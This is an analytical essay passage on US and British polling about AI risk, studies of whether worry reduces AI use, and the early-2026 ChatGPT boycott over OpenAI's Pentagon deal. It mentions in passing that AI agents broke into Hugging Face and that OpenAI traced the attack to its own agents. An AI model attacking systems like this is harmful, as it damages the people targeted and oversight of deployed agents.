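Support for policies depends just as much on the alternatives offered. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63% of Americans supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI in 2023. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who would accept a ban if asked about nothing else presumably choose a milder measure when they can, so the lower figure is not evidence that Americans had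 grown more relaxed.

Polls on the pace of AI development are also hard to compare. In the AP-NORC poll published on 8 October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. Five months earlier, 71% had told The Economist and YouGov that it was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two polls used different samples and probably different wording, which is a likelier explanation for the seven-point gap than a fall in concern over an alarming summer for AI. YouGov draws its respondents from a panel that people sign up to themselves, a method Roser avoids because it can produce badly biased results. He gives the example of a poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited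 panel.

Differences in answer options can also make concern appear to rise. In September, 39% of respondents told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society, 11% said the effect was positive, and the other half were unsure or did not answer. Three weeks later, 57% in the ABC poll said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Ipsos conducted both polls, but almost everyone in the second chose a side. The 18-point difference in negative answers is far too large to attribute to three weeks of news.

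### A three-point rise in a month

A fair comparison between polls requires the same pollster and the same question. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults over the four days to 20 September, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society. That was up from 36% in August and the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March.

The poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so a 3-point rise might seem to be right on the limit. But that margin applies to one poll, and the August figure has an error of its own. Suppose the August sample was also 1,277 and both were simple random samples, in which every adult has the same chance of selection. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far it typically varies by chance, is then:

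√(0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277) = 0.0191, or 1.91 points

Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error:

1.96 × 1.91 = 3.7 points

The real change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 0.7 points to a rise of 6.7. If nobody's opinion had changed, two polls of this size would still differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time.

This calculation understates the poll's error, because online samples are not simple random samples and weighting them to match the population adds error. With the published margin of 3 points for each poll, the margin on the difference is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The percentages are also rounded, so the gap between them could be anywhere from 2 to 4 points.

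Opinion may have stood still, but a real rise of 5 or 6 points would also fit the data. Each poll would need about 4,100 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 3-point rise.

A small rise every month since March would be better evidence of growing concern than one 3-point step between two polls. The Straits Times gives figures only for August and September, and reports that September's was the highest. That record is weak evidence of a trend, because if Reuters/Ipsos asked once a month, September was the seventh reading, and the last of seven has a one-in-seven chance of being the highest even when opinion is flat. The March figure would be more useful. If it was 35% or lower, the rise since then is just outside the simple margin of error.

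March is also the better starting point because the Hugging Face attack was already public by August. A comparison between August and September therefore leaves out the first reactions to the break-ins and mostly captures the effect of the resignation, the essay and whatever else happened that month.

### Before the summer and after it

Quinnipiac asked the same question across the whole period. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that in March, 55% of 1,397 adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier. That 11-point rise came before the break-ins and the warnings. In September the figure was 53%. If the September sample was about as large, the true share probably did not rise by more than 3 points over those six months.

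A survey by Gallup and Bentley University supports the same conclusion. The share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in May 2026 (Gallup, 2026), two months before the Hugging Face attack. It had been 40% in 2023, so the rise only brought it back to about its earlier level.

These questions may be poorly suited to measuring reactions to the news. A person can be terrified that AI agents attacked a company and still expect a chatbot to do her more good than harm in daily life. The October Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to the subject of the warnings. It found that 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future, roughly the same share as in August 2025, before any of the incidents.

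In the same survey, opposition to using AI to choose the targets of military strikes did rise, from 49% to 57% of voters. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports an earlier sample of 4,446 adults with a margin of error of about 2 points, so an 8-point rise is well outside sampling error. The survey was therefore large enough to detect a substantial rise in fear for humanity's future on this measure, had there been one.

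Asking whether AI "could" threaten humanity could still have missed large changes in concern. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% in 2025 and 30% in 2026 might answer yes both times. Small effects are also hard to detect in polls like these. A shift as small as the one after Hoes and Gilardi's extinction headlines might move only a few people in a hundred from no to yes.

Another possibility is that the news arrived after many people had made up their minds. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) describes a survey of 3,488 adults taken from 22 to 28 June, just before the break-ins. In that survey, 52% were already more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned.

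The first of those figures was 37% in November 2021. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the rise came in the next two years, while among younger adults it has continued. Some of the rise may come from a change in the question's wording. Roser notes that Pew's 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, which sound fairly harmless. Pew later dropped that description but reports the results as a single trend.

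Anthis and colleagues found that US adults came to feel significantly more threatened by AI over the same period. They asked identical questions of 1,232 adults in late 2021 and 1,169 different adults in April and May 2023. Between the surveys, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and leading scientists and executives signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. The rise could be due to any of these events, or to people trying the chatbots.

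Recorded concern about the most extreme risk has changed less over the longer term. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The October 2026 figure was almost the same, at 62%, although it covers only registered voters and the wording may have differed.

The flat total may hide a political split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Other polls from the autumn found a similar divide. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three-quarters of Democrats told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, compared with about half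 of Republicans.

Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his supporters may have followed his lead. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, a president would be a station that weakens the signal for some listeners and perhaps strengthens it for others. But YouGov's comparison covers three years, so much of the divide could have opened well before the summer. The split is also incomplete, since 17% of both Trump and Harris voters in the Politico poll thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

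### Coverage, events and everything else

Even a clear rise in concern would not show whether the Hugging Face attack or the coverage of it was the cause, because nearly everyone who heard about the attack heard about it from the news. Polls can't distinguish a reader who became more worried because AI agents broke into a company, and who might have been alarmed by even a dry technical report, from one who reacted to a frightening headline she saw five times in a week.

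The September warnings are even harder to divide this way, because a resignation letter and an essay are themselves messages. In the same months, candidates also argued about data centres, and many people were anxious about work. In June, 53% of Americans feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of a job, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026).

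Researchers could randomly assign people to read a plain account of the attack, a dramatic account with the same facts, or nothing about it. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the presentation, and comparing them with the third would show the effect of learning about the attack.

Researchers can also use a survey already under way when a story breaks, comparing people interviewed just before with people interviewed just after. This helps to rule out slower changes, such as a worsening job market, but it cannot separate the effect of the event from the effect of its coverage. The Annenberg Public Policy Center was conducting a national survey of 1,320 adults when Hugging Face disclosed the attack. The survey closed on 19 July, the day before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents, so it could not measure responses to that finding.

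A third approach is to count news stories about AI danger each week, rate their tone, and compare the results with weekly measures of concern. The most informative weeks would be those when coverage did not match events, such as a week when few outlets reported a serious incident. Monthly polls are too infrequent for this because the resignation and Amodei's essay came only days apart. The direction of influence would still be uncertain, as it was in McCombs and Shaw's study.

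Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't seems simpler. Reuters/Ipsos could have done this because it asked whether people followed the calls for a slowdown, but The Straits Times' report does not break down the other answers by that question. With 69% following, the two groups would contain about 880 and 400 people, and a difference of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance.

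A larger difference would be hard to interpret because, as with Brewer and colleagues' finding about technology news, people's existing attitudes may have led them to the coverage. Some respondents will also exaggerate how closely they followed it. Interviewing the same people before and after the warnings, and asking about details of the story to check what they knew, would best address these problems. People can also follow a warning closely and reject it. Landymore reports that 26% of those in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were talking about existential risk as a marketing stunt.

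## Whether worried people use AI less

To find out whether worry keeps people away from AI, researchers have to measure worry and use in the same people, because someone who is worried may still use a chatbot every day and someone who isn't may never have tried one. Most researchers who have done this relied on people's own reports of how often they use AI. Others asked only what people intend to do.

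### A British survey of worry and weekly use

Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, analysed 9,172 responses to a British government survey from 2023 and 2024. They wanted to explain why men use generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images) more than women do. In their main results, 15.5% of women and 20.9% of men said they used it for personal purposes at least once a week. The gap was much wider among people worried about AI's effect on mental health, at 16.8 percentage points according to the main text and 19.5 according to the appendix.

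The survey recorded which risks each person saw in AI, and they built an index from four of them: mental health, the climate and environment, data privacy, and jobs. A risk counts as 1 if the person named it and 0 if not, and the index is the average of the four. Someone who named only privacy and jobs would score:

(0 + 0 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 0.5

The index counts how many kinds of risk worry a person and doesn't measure how strongly they feel. Someone who is terrified of losing her job but not worried about the other three risks scores 0.25, while someone mildly worried about all four scores 1. None of the four items is about losing control of advanced AI, so the index can't show whether fear of extinction affects how much people use AI.

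The appendix gives weekly personal use in 2024 for people who named each risk. The last row shows a risk that the survey covered but the index leaves out.

| Risk named | People | Women using AI weekly | Men using AI weekly | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the 2024 survey | 4,927 | 14.7% | 20.4% | 17.5% |
| Mental health | 490 | 13.9% | 33.4% | 22.2% |
| Climate | 426 | 18.7% | 27.8% | 23.1% |
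| Data privacy | 1,205 | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.4% |
| Job losses | 1,864 | 11.9% | 18.7% | 15.0% |
| Loss of human agency | 1,400 | 10.6% | 15.9% | 13.2% |

People who named mental health or the climate as a risk used AI more than average, and people who named jobs or privacy used it less. Among those who named mental health, men used AI much more than women. That gap comes almost entirely from the men, who used AI far more than other men. The women used it about as often as women in general, so the gap is not evidence that worry kept women from using AI.

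Stephany and Duszynski nevertheless write that all four concerns are associated with lower AI use among women. Their figure for climate concern shows higher use, although only about 200 women named that risk and the difference could be due to chance.

Perhaps people learn about some of these risks by using AI or reading about it. Age could also explain part of the pattern. Weekly AI use was 27% among people aged 18 to 24 and 5% among those aged 75 and over, and younger people may be more likely to think of mental health or the climate. Jobs and privacy make up 77% of all mentions of the four risks, so the index mainly reflects the two worries that are associated with lower use.

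Loss of human agency is the item in the table closest to worry about advanced AI, and the people who named it used AI less than any other group shown. But they could have been thinking of something like a computer deciding a mortgage application rather than advanced AI, and the percentages are not adjusted for age.

The study's most striking number is a gap of 45.7 points between men and women who worried about mental health and had a good understanding of AI. I would not put much weight on it, because Stephany and Duszynski compared many groups of at least 50 people, each defined by a combination of characteristics, and the largest of many gaps between small groups is usually exaggerated. The appendix also reports the same gap as 48.9 points.

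### What the models and the matching add

They then tested how well the risk index predicts who uses AI weekly. For men and women in three age bands, they fitted separate random forests, which are models that combine the predictions of many decision trees. The models also took account of education, occupation and how well people said they understood AI.

The models had AUCs between 0.61 and 0.70. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen weekly user a higher score than a randomly chosen person who is not one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1, so these models did better than chance but still ranked many pairs in the wrong order.

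The risk index supplied 9% to 20% of the models' predictive power. Among young adults, it was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. These scores measure how much the index helps predict AI use, not whether worried people use AI more or less. The table makes it quite plausible that worry goes with less use among some people and more use among others.

Stephany and Duszynski paired people surveyed in 2023 with people surveyed in 2024 who were similar in age, gender, education and occupation. They then checked whether the 2024 person was more likely to use AI more than the 2023 person if they were also more optimistic about its effect on society. Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 person used AI more in 34% of the pairs where she was more optimistic, compared with 14% of the pairs where she was not.

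The 14% and 34% are shares of pairs, each made up of two different women, so they do not show that young women's use rose from 14% to 34%. If optimists have always used AI more than pessimists, an optimist from 2024 will tend to use it more than the pessimist from 2023 she is paired with, even if nobody has changed her mind. The matching therefore cannot show that becoming more optimistic leads anyone to use AI, and Stephany and Duszynski say that it does not identify causes.

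The corresponding shares for young men were 22% and 38%. Only the women's difference was statistically significant, but the differences, 20 points for women and 16 for men, are too close to establish that optimism matters more to women. A person can also expect AI to benefit society and still fear for her own job, so optimism is not simply the opposite of worry.

### Worry as a result of use

Using AI may reduce worry. Someone who tries a chatbot and finds it helpful, or very bad at arithmetic, may stop seeing it as a threat. If so, regular users would be less worried than other people even if worry had never stopped anyone from using AI.

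In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) treat AI use as an explanation of worry. They surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and expected people with experience of ChatGPT to be less concerned about AI. Experience was one of the main variables associated with concern. Another team treats worry as an explanation of use, and the same correlation could support either view.

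*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) points out, in discussing data from a Pew survey, that questioning each person only once cannot show whether using AI shapes people's attitudes or their attitudes determine whether they start using it. The British data cover two years but have the same weakness, because the survey questioned different people each time.

Non-users may also have reasons other than worry, such as thinking AI isn't useful. In the survey reported in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most non-users had a low opinion of both generative AI's capabilities and its impact, while users were overwhelmingly positive about both. Non-users made up only 6.5% of respondents, so their answers are at most a rough indication of what non-users think.

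People may also under-report their use of AI because they think others disapprove of it, as *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) notes. If people who worry about AI are more embarrassed to admit using it, part of the link between worry and low use in surveys will come from under-reporting.

The link between worrying about AI and using it is unlikely to be simple. In a small study, *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) asked 139 students, most of them on technical courses, to rate ten uses of AI, such as a system that ranks job applicants or a drone that responds to threats. The riskier students thought a use was, the less willing they were to adopt it. Yet students who specialised in AI were more concerned than the others about named risks, such as bias and job losses, and more willing to adopt AI. They saw less risk in the ten examples,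 which did not name any risks. People can apparently worry about AI in general without seeing much danger in a particular product. The study measured only what students said they would do, and most of the ten systems were not ones they could choose to install.

### An experiment on AI's energy use

Random assignment addresses the problem of whether worry or AI use came first. For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) preregistered their main predictions, recruited Americans through Prolific and analysed answers from 2,142 of them. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one short text about AI and the environment.

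The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with energy-saving policies and cleaner power. The negative text, which mentioned ChatGPT by name, warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Half of each group read that the information came from a scientist, and half that it came from a news report. The source made almost no difference, so the table combines the two halves.

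All answers were on scales from −100 to 100. Effects are point differences from the control group, and "n.s." means not statistically significant. The thermostat scores are reversed here so that higher numbers mean a stronger preference for the AI version.

| What people rated | Control group's average | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
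| AI's effect on humanity | +32.8 | +1.8 (n.s.) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +41.7 | −4.2 (n.s.) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +6.7 | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Expected change in own chatbot use over six months | +25.9 | −0.6 (n.s.) | −9.3 |
| Likelihood of buying a chatbot subscription | −47.3 | +8.0 | −4.1 (n.s.) |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | −19.6 | +11.2 | +2.3 (n.s.) |

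Beliefs about the environment, the subject of both texts, changed most. The negative text also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, which it did not mention. People may have a general opinion of AI that bad news about any of its effects can lower.

The effects on policy views were smaller and less certain. The rise in support for regulation is statistically significant only under a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction and so halves the P value, here from 0.053 to 0.027. Brodeur and colleagues had preregistered that direction, so the test is legitimate, but the evidence is weak. The negative text's effect on support for subsidies disappears without adjustments for people's backgrounds and habits.

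The most direct evidence about use is that reading the warning lowered expected chatbot use by 9.3 points. This effect is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remains without those adjustments, though it shrinks to 6.8 points. Participants were asked how they expected their use to change over the next six months. The control group averaged +25.9, so readers of the warning still averaged about +17. They expected to use chatbots more than they already did, but the increase they expected was smaller than the control group's.

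Brodeur and colleagues conclude from the results on appliances that "optimism sells, but pessimism does not deter adoption". That fits the results for thermostats but not for chatbots, perhaps because the two texts were about different products. The positive text described energy savings in buildings and made smart thermostats more attractive. The negative text described the electricity that systems like ChatGPT consume and made people expect to use chatbots less. This explanation doesn't account for the positive text's effect on interest in chatbot subscriptions, since that text did not mention chatbots.

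The experiment is a limited guide to behaviour. People answered within minutes of reading, there was no follow-up, and the purpose of the text was obvious. The participants were also experienced users. Before the experiment, average use in the control group was more than once or twice a week but less than daily, and about 18% already paid for a chatbot. Regular users may be harder to deter than people who have never started.

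Personal use also contributes more directly to environmental harm than to most other AI risks. Asking a chatbot fewer questions saves a little electricity, so cutting down is a sensible response to worry about energy, but it would do nothing noticeable to prevent extinction. Fear of extinction could well therefore reduce people's use less than worry about energy does, although the experiment did not test this.

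### How much behaviour changes when intentions do

The best-known answer comes from research mostly outside AI. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to groups, produced a significantly stronger intention in one group than in the other, and then compared what the groups did.

On average, the treated and comparison groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations in intentions and 0.36 in behaviour. This means a randomly chosen person from the treated group had a stronger intention than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 68% of the time, and did more of the behaviour about 60% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

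Changing intentions therefore does change behaviour, by roughly half as much, though even that may overstate the effect of intentions. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, a review by Conner and Norman (2025), reports that Webb and Sheeran also looked at 15 experiments that had not noticeably changed intentions. Behaviour in those experiments still differed by 0.20 standard deviations. Some treatments evidently change behaviour in other ways, such as by making people more confident that they can act, and such effects probably account for part of the 0.36.

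Later reviews found smaller differences in behaviour than in intentions, but their estimates varied. In 11 experiments on physical activity, the difference was 0.45 in intentions and 0.15 in behaviour. In 25 experiments on exercise and healthy eating, it was 0.64 in intentions and 0.41 in behaviour.

These ratios allow a rough guess at how much the negative text would reduce actual chatbot use. The published standard errors imply that expected use had a standard deviation of about 36 points, so the text lowered expected use by 0.19 to 0.26 standard deviations, depending on the adjustments. If behaviour changes by a third to a half as much as intentions do, actual use would fall by about 0.06 to 0.13 standard deviations. At the top of that range, someone who read the text would use chatbots less than someone who didn't in about 54% of random pairings.

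The true effect could easily be smaller. Conner and Norman report that experiments which changed people's attitudes had less effect on behaviour when they aimed to get people to do less of something. The effect was also weaker for things people do often, such as eating, than for things they do rarely, such as going for a cancer screening. Cutting down on chatbot use means doing less of something many people do every day.

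Intentions also predict behaviour much better if they remain stable. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people with stable intentions and 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered. An expectation that someone forms while reading a paragraph about Ireland's electricity is unlikely to be stable.

How people feel when they do something predicts changes in their behaviour better than whether they think it is useful or harmful. Worry about AI is usually a judgement about its effects on the world, while daily use depends more on whether the chatbot is pleasant and saves time. Someone can think AI is bad for society and still use a chatbot because she likes not having to write her own cover letter.

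Researchers disagree about how much can be learned from intentions alone. After Sinclair and colleagues published their experiment on climate messages, Dablander and others objected that such studies must measure behaviour to support meaningful conclusions. In their *Reply to Dablander et al* (2025), Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues agreed that intentions differ from behaviour, but argued that finding out what changes intentions is a valuable first step. Measuring intentions seems a reasonable way to choose which messages deserve an expensive test of behaviour, but finding out whether worried people use AI less requires measuring how much they use it.

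### Why use and concern can both rise

If worry had a strong effect on use, one might expect the growth of AI to slow as concern rose, but there is little sign of that. In the Pew surveys described earlier, concern about AI and the share of Americans who had ever used ChatGPT both rose substantially. (The share who have ever used it cannot show worried people giving up, since someone who tried ChatGPT once and swore off it still counts.)

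Monthly traffic is a better measure because it excludes people who have stopped using AI. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses Similarweb's web traffic estimates for 37 countries, including the United States. On average, about 18% of the population visited the website of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in January 2025, and 28% in January 2026. The average visit also grew longer, from about 4.5 minutes in mid-2024 to more than 5.5 minutes in early 2026.

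The estimates leave out people who use only the apps, so they probably understate the total. They count each person once, even if that person visits several of the three sites, so a worried user who switches from one company's chatbot to another's does not change the total.

An invented example shows how worry could deter people while use soars. Suppose 40% of a population is worried about AI. One in ten of the worried people uses it, compared with two in ten of the others. Total use is:

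0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 20% = 16%

Three years later, half the population is worried. Meanwhile chatbots have improved, and use has risen by 20 points in both groups:

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 40% = 35%

Suppose also that worry explains the whole 10-point difference between the groups. If the worried share had stayed at 40%, total use would have reached 36%, so the spread of worry reduced growth by one point. If nobody had been worried, use would have reached 40%. Worry has therefore kept one person in twenty from using AI, even though concern and use both rose overall.

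In the British survey, weekly personal use rose in a single year from 9.7% to 14.7% among women and from 14.3% to 20.4% among men. A rise of that size would hide a deterrent effect of one or two percentage points.

People's use of AI can increase whatever they think of it. Companies build AI into software that people already have, and the OECD suggests that this, along with employer-paid subscriptions, may explain why older people favour Microsoft's Copilot. An employee whose manager expects her to use AI may not feel free to refuse. In the British survey, the gap between men and women in weekly use at work narrowed from 3.5 to 2.2 points in a year, while the gap in personal use widened from 4.6 to 5.7.

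Worry can even be a reason to use AI. A translator who thinks AI will take her work may decide to learn to use it before her competitors do. Giving it up would make her work slower and reduce her income, and it would not slow the technology down. Her worry would then have increased her use of AI, but in a survey she would count as evidence that worry does not affect behaviour.

The age pattern also suggests that people can worry about AI and still use it. More than half of people aged 25 to 34 in OECD countries used chatbots in February 2026, compared with about 8% of those aged 65 and over. In the United States, young adults are also the group whose concern Pew found has kept rising. These comparisons are between whole age groups, so they do not establish that the same young people are both worried and using AI, but with so many young users, many probably are.

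### Following the same people

The totals don't show how much faster use would have grown if people had been less worried. To estimate that, researchers would need to measure concern first and then record what the same people do. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* shows that the second step is possible. It uses records of the websites that a large panel of American households visited from 2021 to 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release. Such records avoid relying on people to report their own use accurately, but they don't show whether anyone in the household was worried. Stephany and Duszynski likewise recommend combining surveys with records of use, or questioning the same people repeatedly.

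A study of this kind would have to compare people who used AI equally often at the start, because light users are more worried and are likely to remain light users anyway. It would also need to measure use at work and at home separately, because people have more choice about using AI at home.

An experiment would be more convincing still. Researchers could ask volunteers for permission to record their chatbot use, give half of them a warning about AI and the other half an article on another subject, and compare the two groups' use over the next few months. They would need roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is about what one would expect from a single short text, based on the research on intentions.

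## The ChatGPT boycott of early 2026

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment, but events in early 2026 provided a rougher test of whether people act on their worries about AI. At the end of February, OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the US military, and Americans began deleting ChatGPT at several times the usual rate. The evidence comes from app and web-traffic data, which show what people did but not how worried they were or what worried them.

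### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's deal

Anthropic already supplied Claude to the military, which wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, dated 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to drop two limits, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He argued that AI can assemble scattered personal records into a complete picture of anyone's life, and that current models are too unreliable to control weapons on their own.

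The next day, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products within six months. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. Hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the same two limits and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract allowed "all lawful purposes", and it barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or policy required human control. OpenAI argued that it could still enforce its limits because it would run the models on its own cloud systems and keep its staff involved. On 2 March it added wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from companies,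 which Amodei had specifically warned about.

The boycott campaign, QuitGPT, began before the Pentagon deal, which later gave it a much bigger story. According to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*, activists started it after learning that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political fund supporting Trump. They also objected that the US immigration agency ICE screened job applicants with a tool built on an OpenAI model.

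### How the coverage contrasted the two companies

Many reports presented Anthropic as principled and OpenAI as opportunistic. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*, opened with Anthropic's "moral stand". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*, reported that users accused OpenAI of opportunism because Altman had supported Anthropic's position before signing his own deal. Altman conceded that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The Intercept (2026) told readers not to expect proof that OpenAI's safeguards would hold, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* disputed that the safeguards matched Anthropic's.

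The contrast left out some awkward facts. In his statement, Amodei boasted of Claude's use in military planning and cyber operations, and acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies robotics, told the Associated Press that Amodei had "caused this mess" by exaggerating what the technology could do. Not all coverage took Anthropic's side on the contract. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reported that the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's.

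The Irish Examiner opinion piece *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* contained all four parts of Entman's definition of framing (problem, cause, judgement and remedy) in little more than its headline. Experimental warnings about AI have rarely included a next step for readers, whereas this piece included a request for "10 seconds of your time". Nobody seems to have counted how many stories took each side, so these examples illustrate the coverage but can't show how common each view was.

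### A 295% rise without a base number

The most widely repeated figure comes from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, reported that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on the Friday and by another 51% on the Saturday. Together these roughly doubled its downloads in two days:

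1.37 × 1.51 = 2.07

A 295% rise means that almost four times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. Sensor Tower published no base number, so deletions could have risen from 10,000 to 39,500, for example, or from 100,000 to 395,000.

A second figure gives a better sense of scale. From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls averaged three times their level over the previous 30 days. In those four days, then, ChatGPT had its usual uninstalls plus about eight ordinary days' worth of extra ones:

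4 × (3 − 1) = 8

People delete apps all the time, so eight extra days' worth of deletions is a noticeable loss but not a collapse. Deleting the app also doesn't close an account or cancel a subscription.

The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less. Its US daily users fell by 13% on the Saturday and 5% on the Sunday, but part of that was probably the normal weekend dip. They were down only 2% from the previous week. Visits to its website were 17% lower on Sunday 1 March than on Monday 23 February, but this comparison also includes a weekend effect.

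Claude's growth looked large partly because it had few users to begin with. On 2 March, daily users worldwide rose by 10% for Claude and 3% for ChatGPT. Lee put ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times the size of Claude's. If the same ratio applies to daily users, Claude's gain was equal to about 0.17% of ChatGPT's daily users (10% ÷ 60).

### The campaign's count

QuitGPT reported 17,000 pledges early on and 700,000 by mid-February, before the Pentagon deal. On 2 March, it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had "taken action" (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). Its claimed total then rose to 2.5 million and, by June, to four million.

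These are the campaign's own figures, and "action" includes very different things. According to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, the 2.5 million had cancelled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or shared news of their boycott on social media. Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* quotes the campaign's website, which bases the four million on "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data". The figures might count someone three times for signing, posting about the boycott and deleting the app, and might also include people who only shared a post and kept using ChatGPT.

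Some reports dropped these qualifications. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported that the 2.5 million had "already left". The OECD's machine-written summary, *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), presented the earlier figure of 1.5 million as the number of people the campaign had mobilised. Even if all 2.5 million had used ChatGPT weekly and left for good, they would have made up less than 0.3% of its more than 900 million weekly users.

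### How much of the change lasted

Two firms published monthly figures that extend beyond the first weekend. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) measures worldwide referrals, which are visits to websites that begin with a click in a chatbot. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of briefs, estimates each leading chatbot app's share of daily users in the United States.

| Share in 2026 | January | February | March | April |
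|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, referrals (Statcounter) | 0.92% | 1.37% | 2.91% | 2.66% |
| ChatGPT, referrals (Statcounter) | 80.51% | 79.98% | 78.16% | 76.85% |
| Claude, US daily app users (Apptopia) | 1.5% | about 4% | about 10% | 13.1% |
| ChatGPT, US daily app users (Apptopia) | 45.3% | not given | 38.7% | 38.1% |

In Statcounter's figures, Claude gained 1.54 points in March and was still 1.29 points above its February level in April. The proportion of the March gain that remained was:

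(2.66 − 1.37) ÷ (2.91 − 1.37) = 0.84, or 84%

This assumes that Claude's share would otherwise have stayed at its February level, but it had already risen by 0.45 points that month. At that rate, it would have reached 1.82% in March and 2.27% in April without the dispute. Its actual share was 1.09 points above that trend in March and 0.39 points above it in April, so only about 36% of the extra gain remained. That estimate is probably too low, since February was an unusually good month for Claude and its share had fallen in January. Under either assumption, some of the gain lasted at least a month longer than the headlines.

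Referrals are an imperfect measure of use because they miss people who never click a link, such as someone who has a chatbot draft letters all day. TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026) made the common mistake of treating ChatGPT's share of referrals as its amount of use. A share can fall while use grows if rivals grow faster. In Apptopia's app data, Claude did not fall back in April.

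According to Apptopia's May brief, total daily use of US chatbot apps in April was 1.5% below March but 3.8% above February. A mass rejection of chatbots would have lowered the total, so these figures suggest that people switched products rather than gave up AI.

The March data suggest that many people also added Claude without dropping another app. For every 100 daily users the apps had between them in February, they had 105 in March. Claude went from about 4 to about 10.5, a gain of 6.5, while all the other apps together went from about 96 to 94.5, a loss of only 1.5. Someone who opened both Claude and ChatGPT on the same day may count twice in these totals, so the overall growth would fit people trying a second chatbot while keeping the first.

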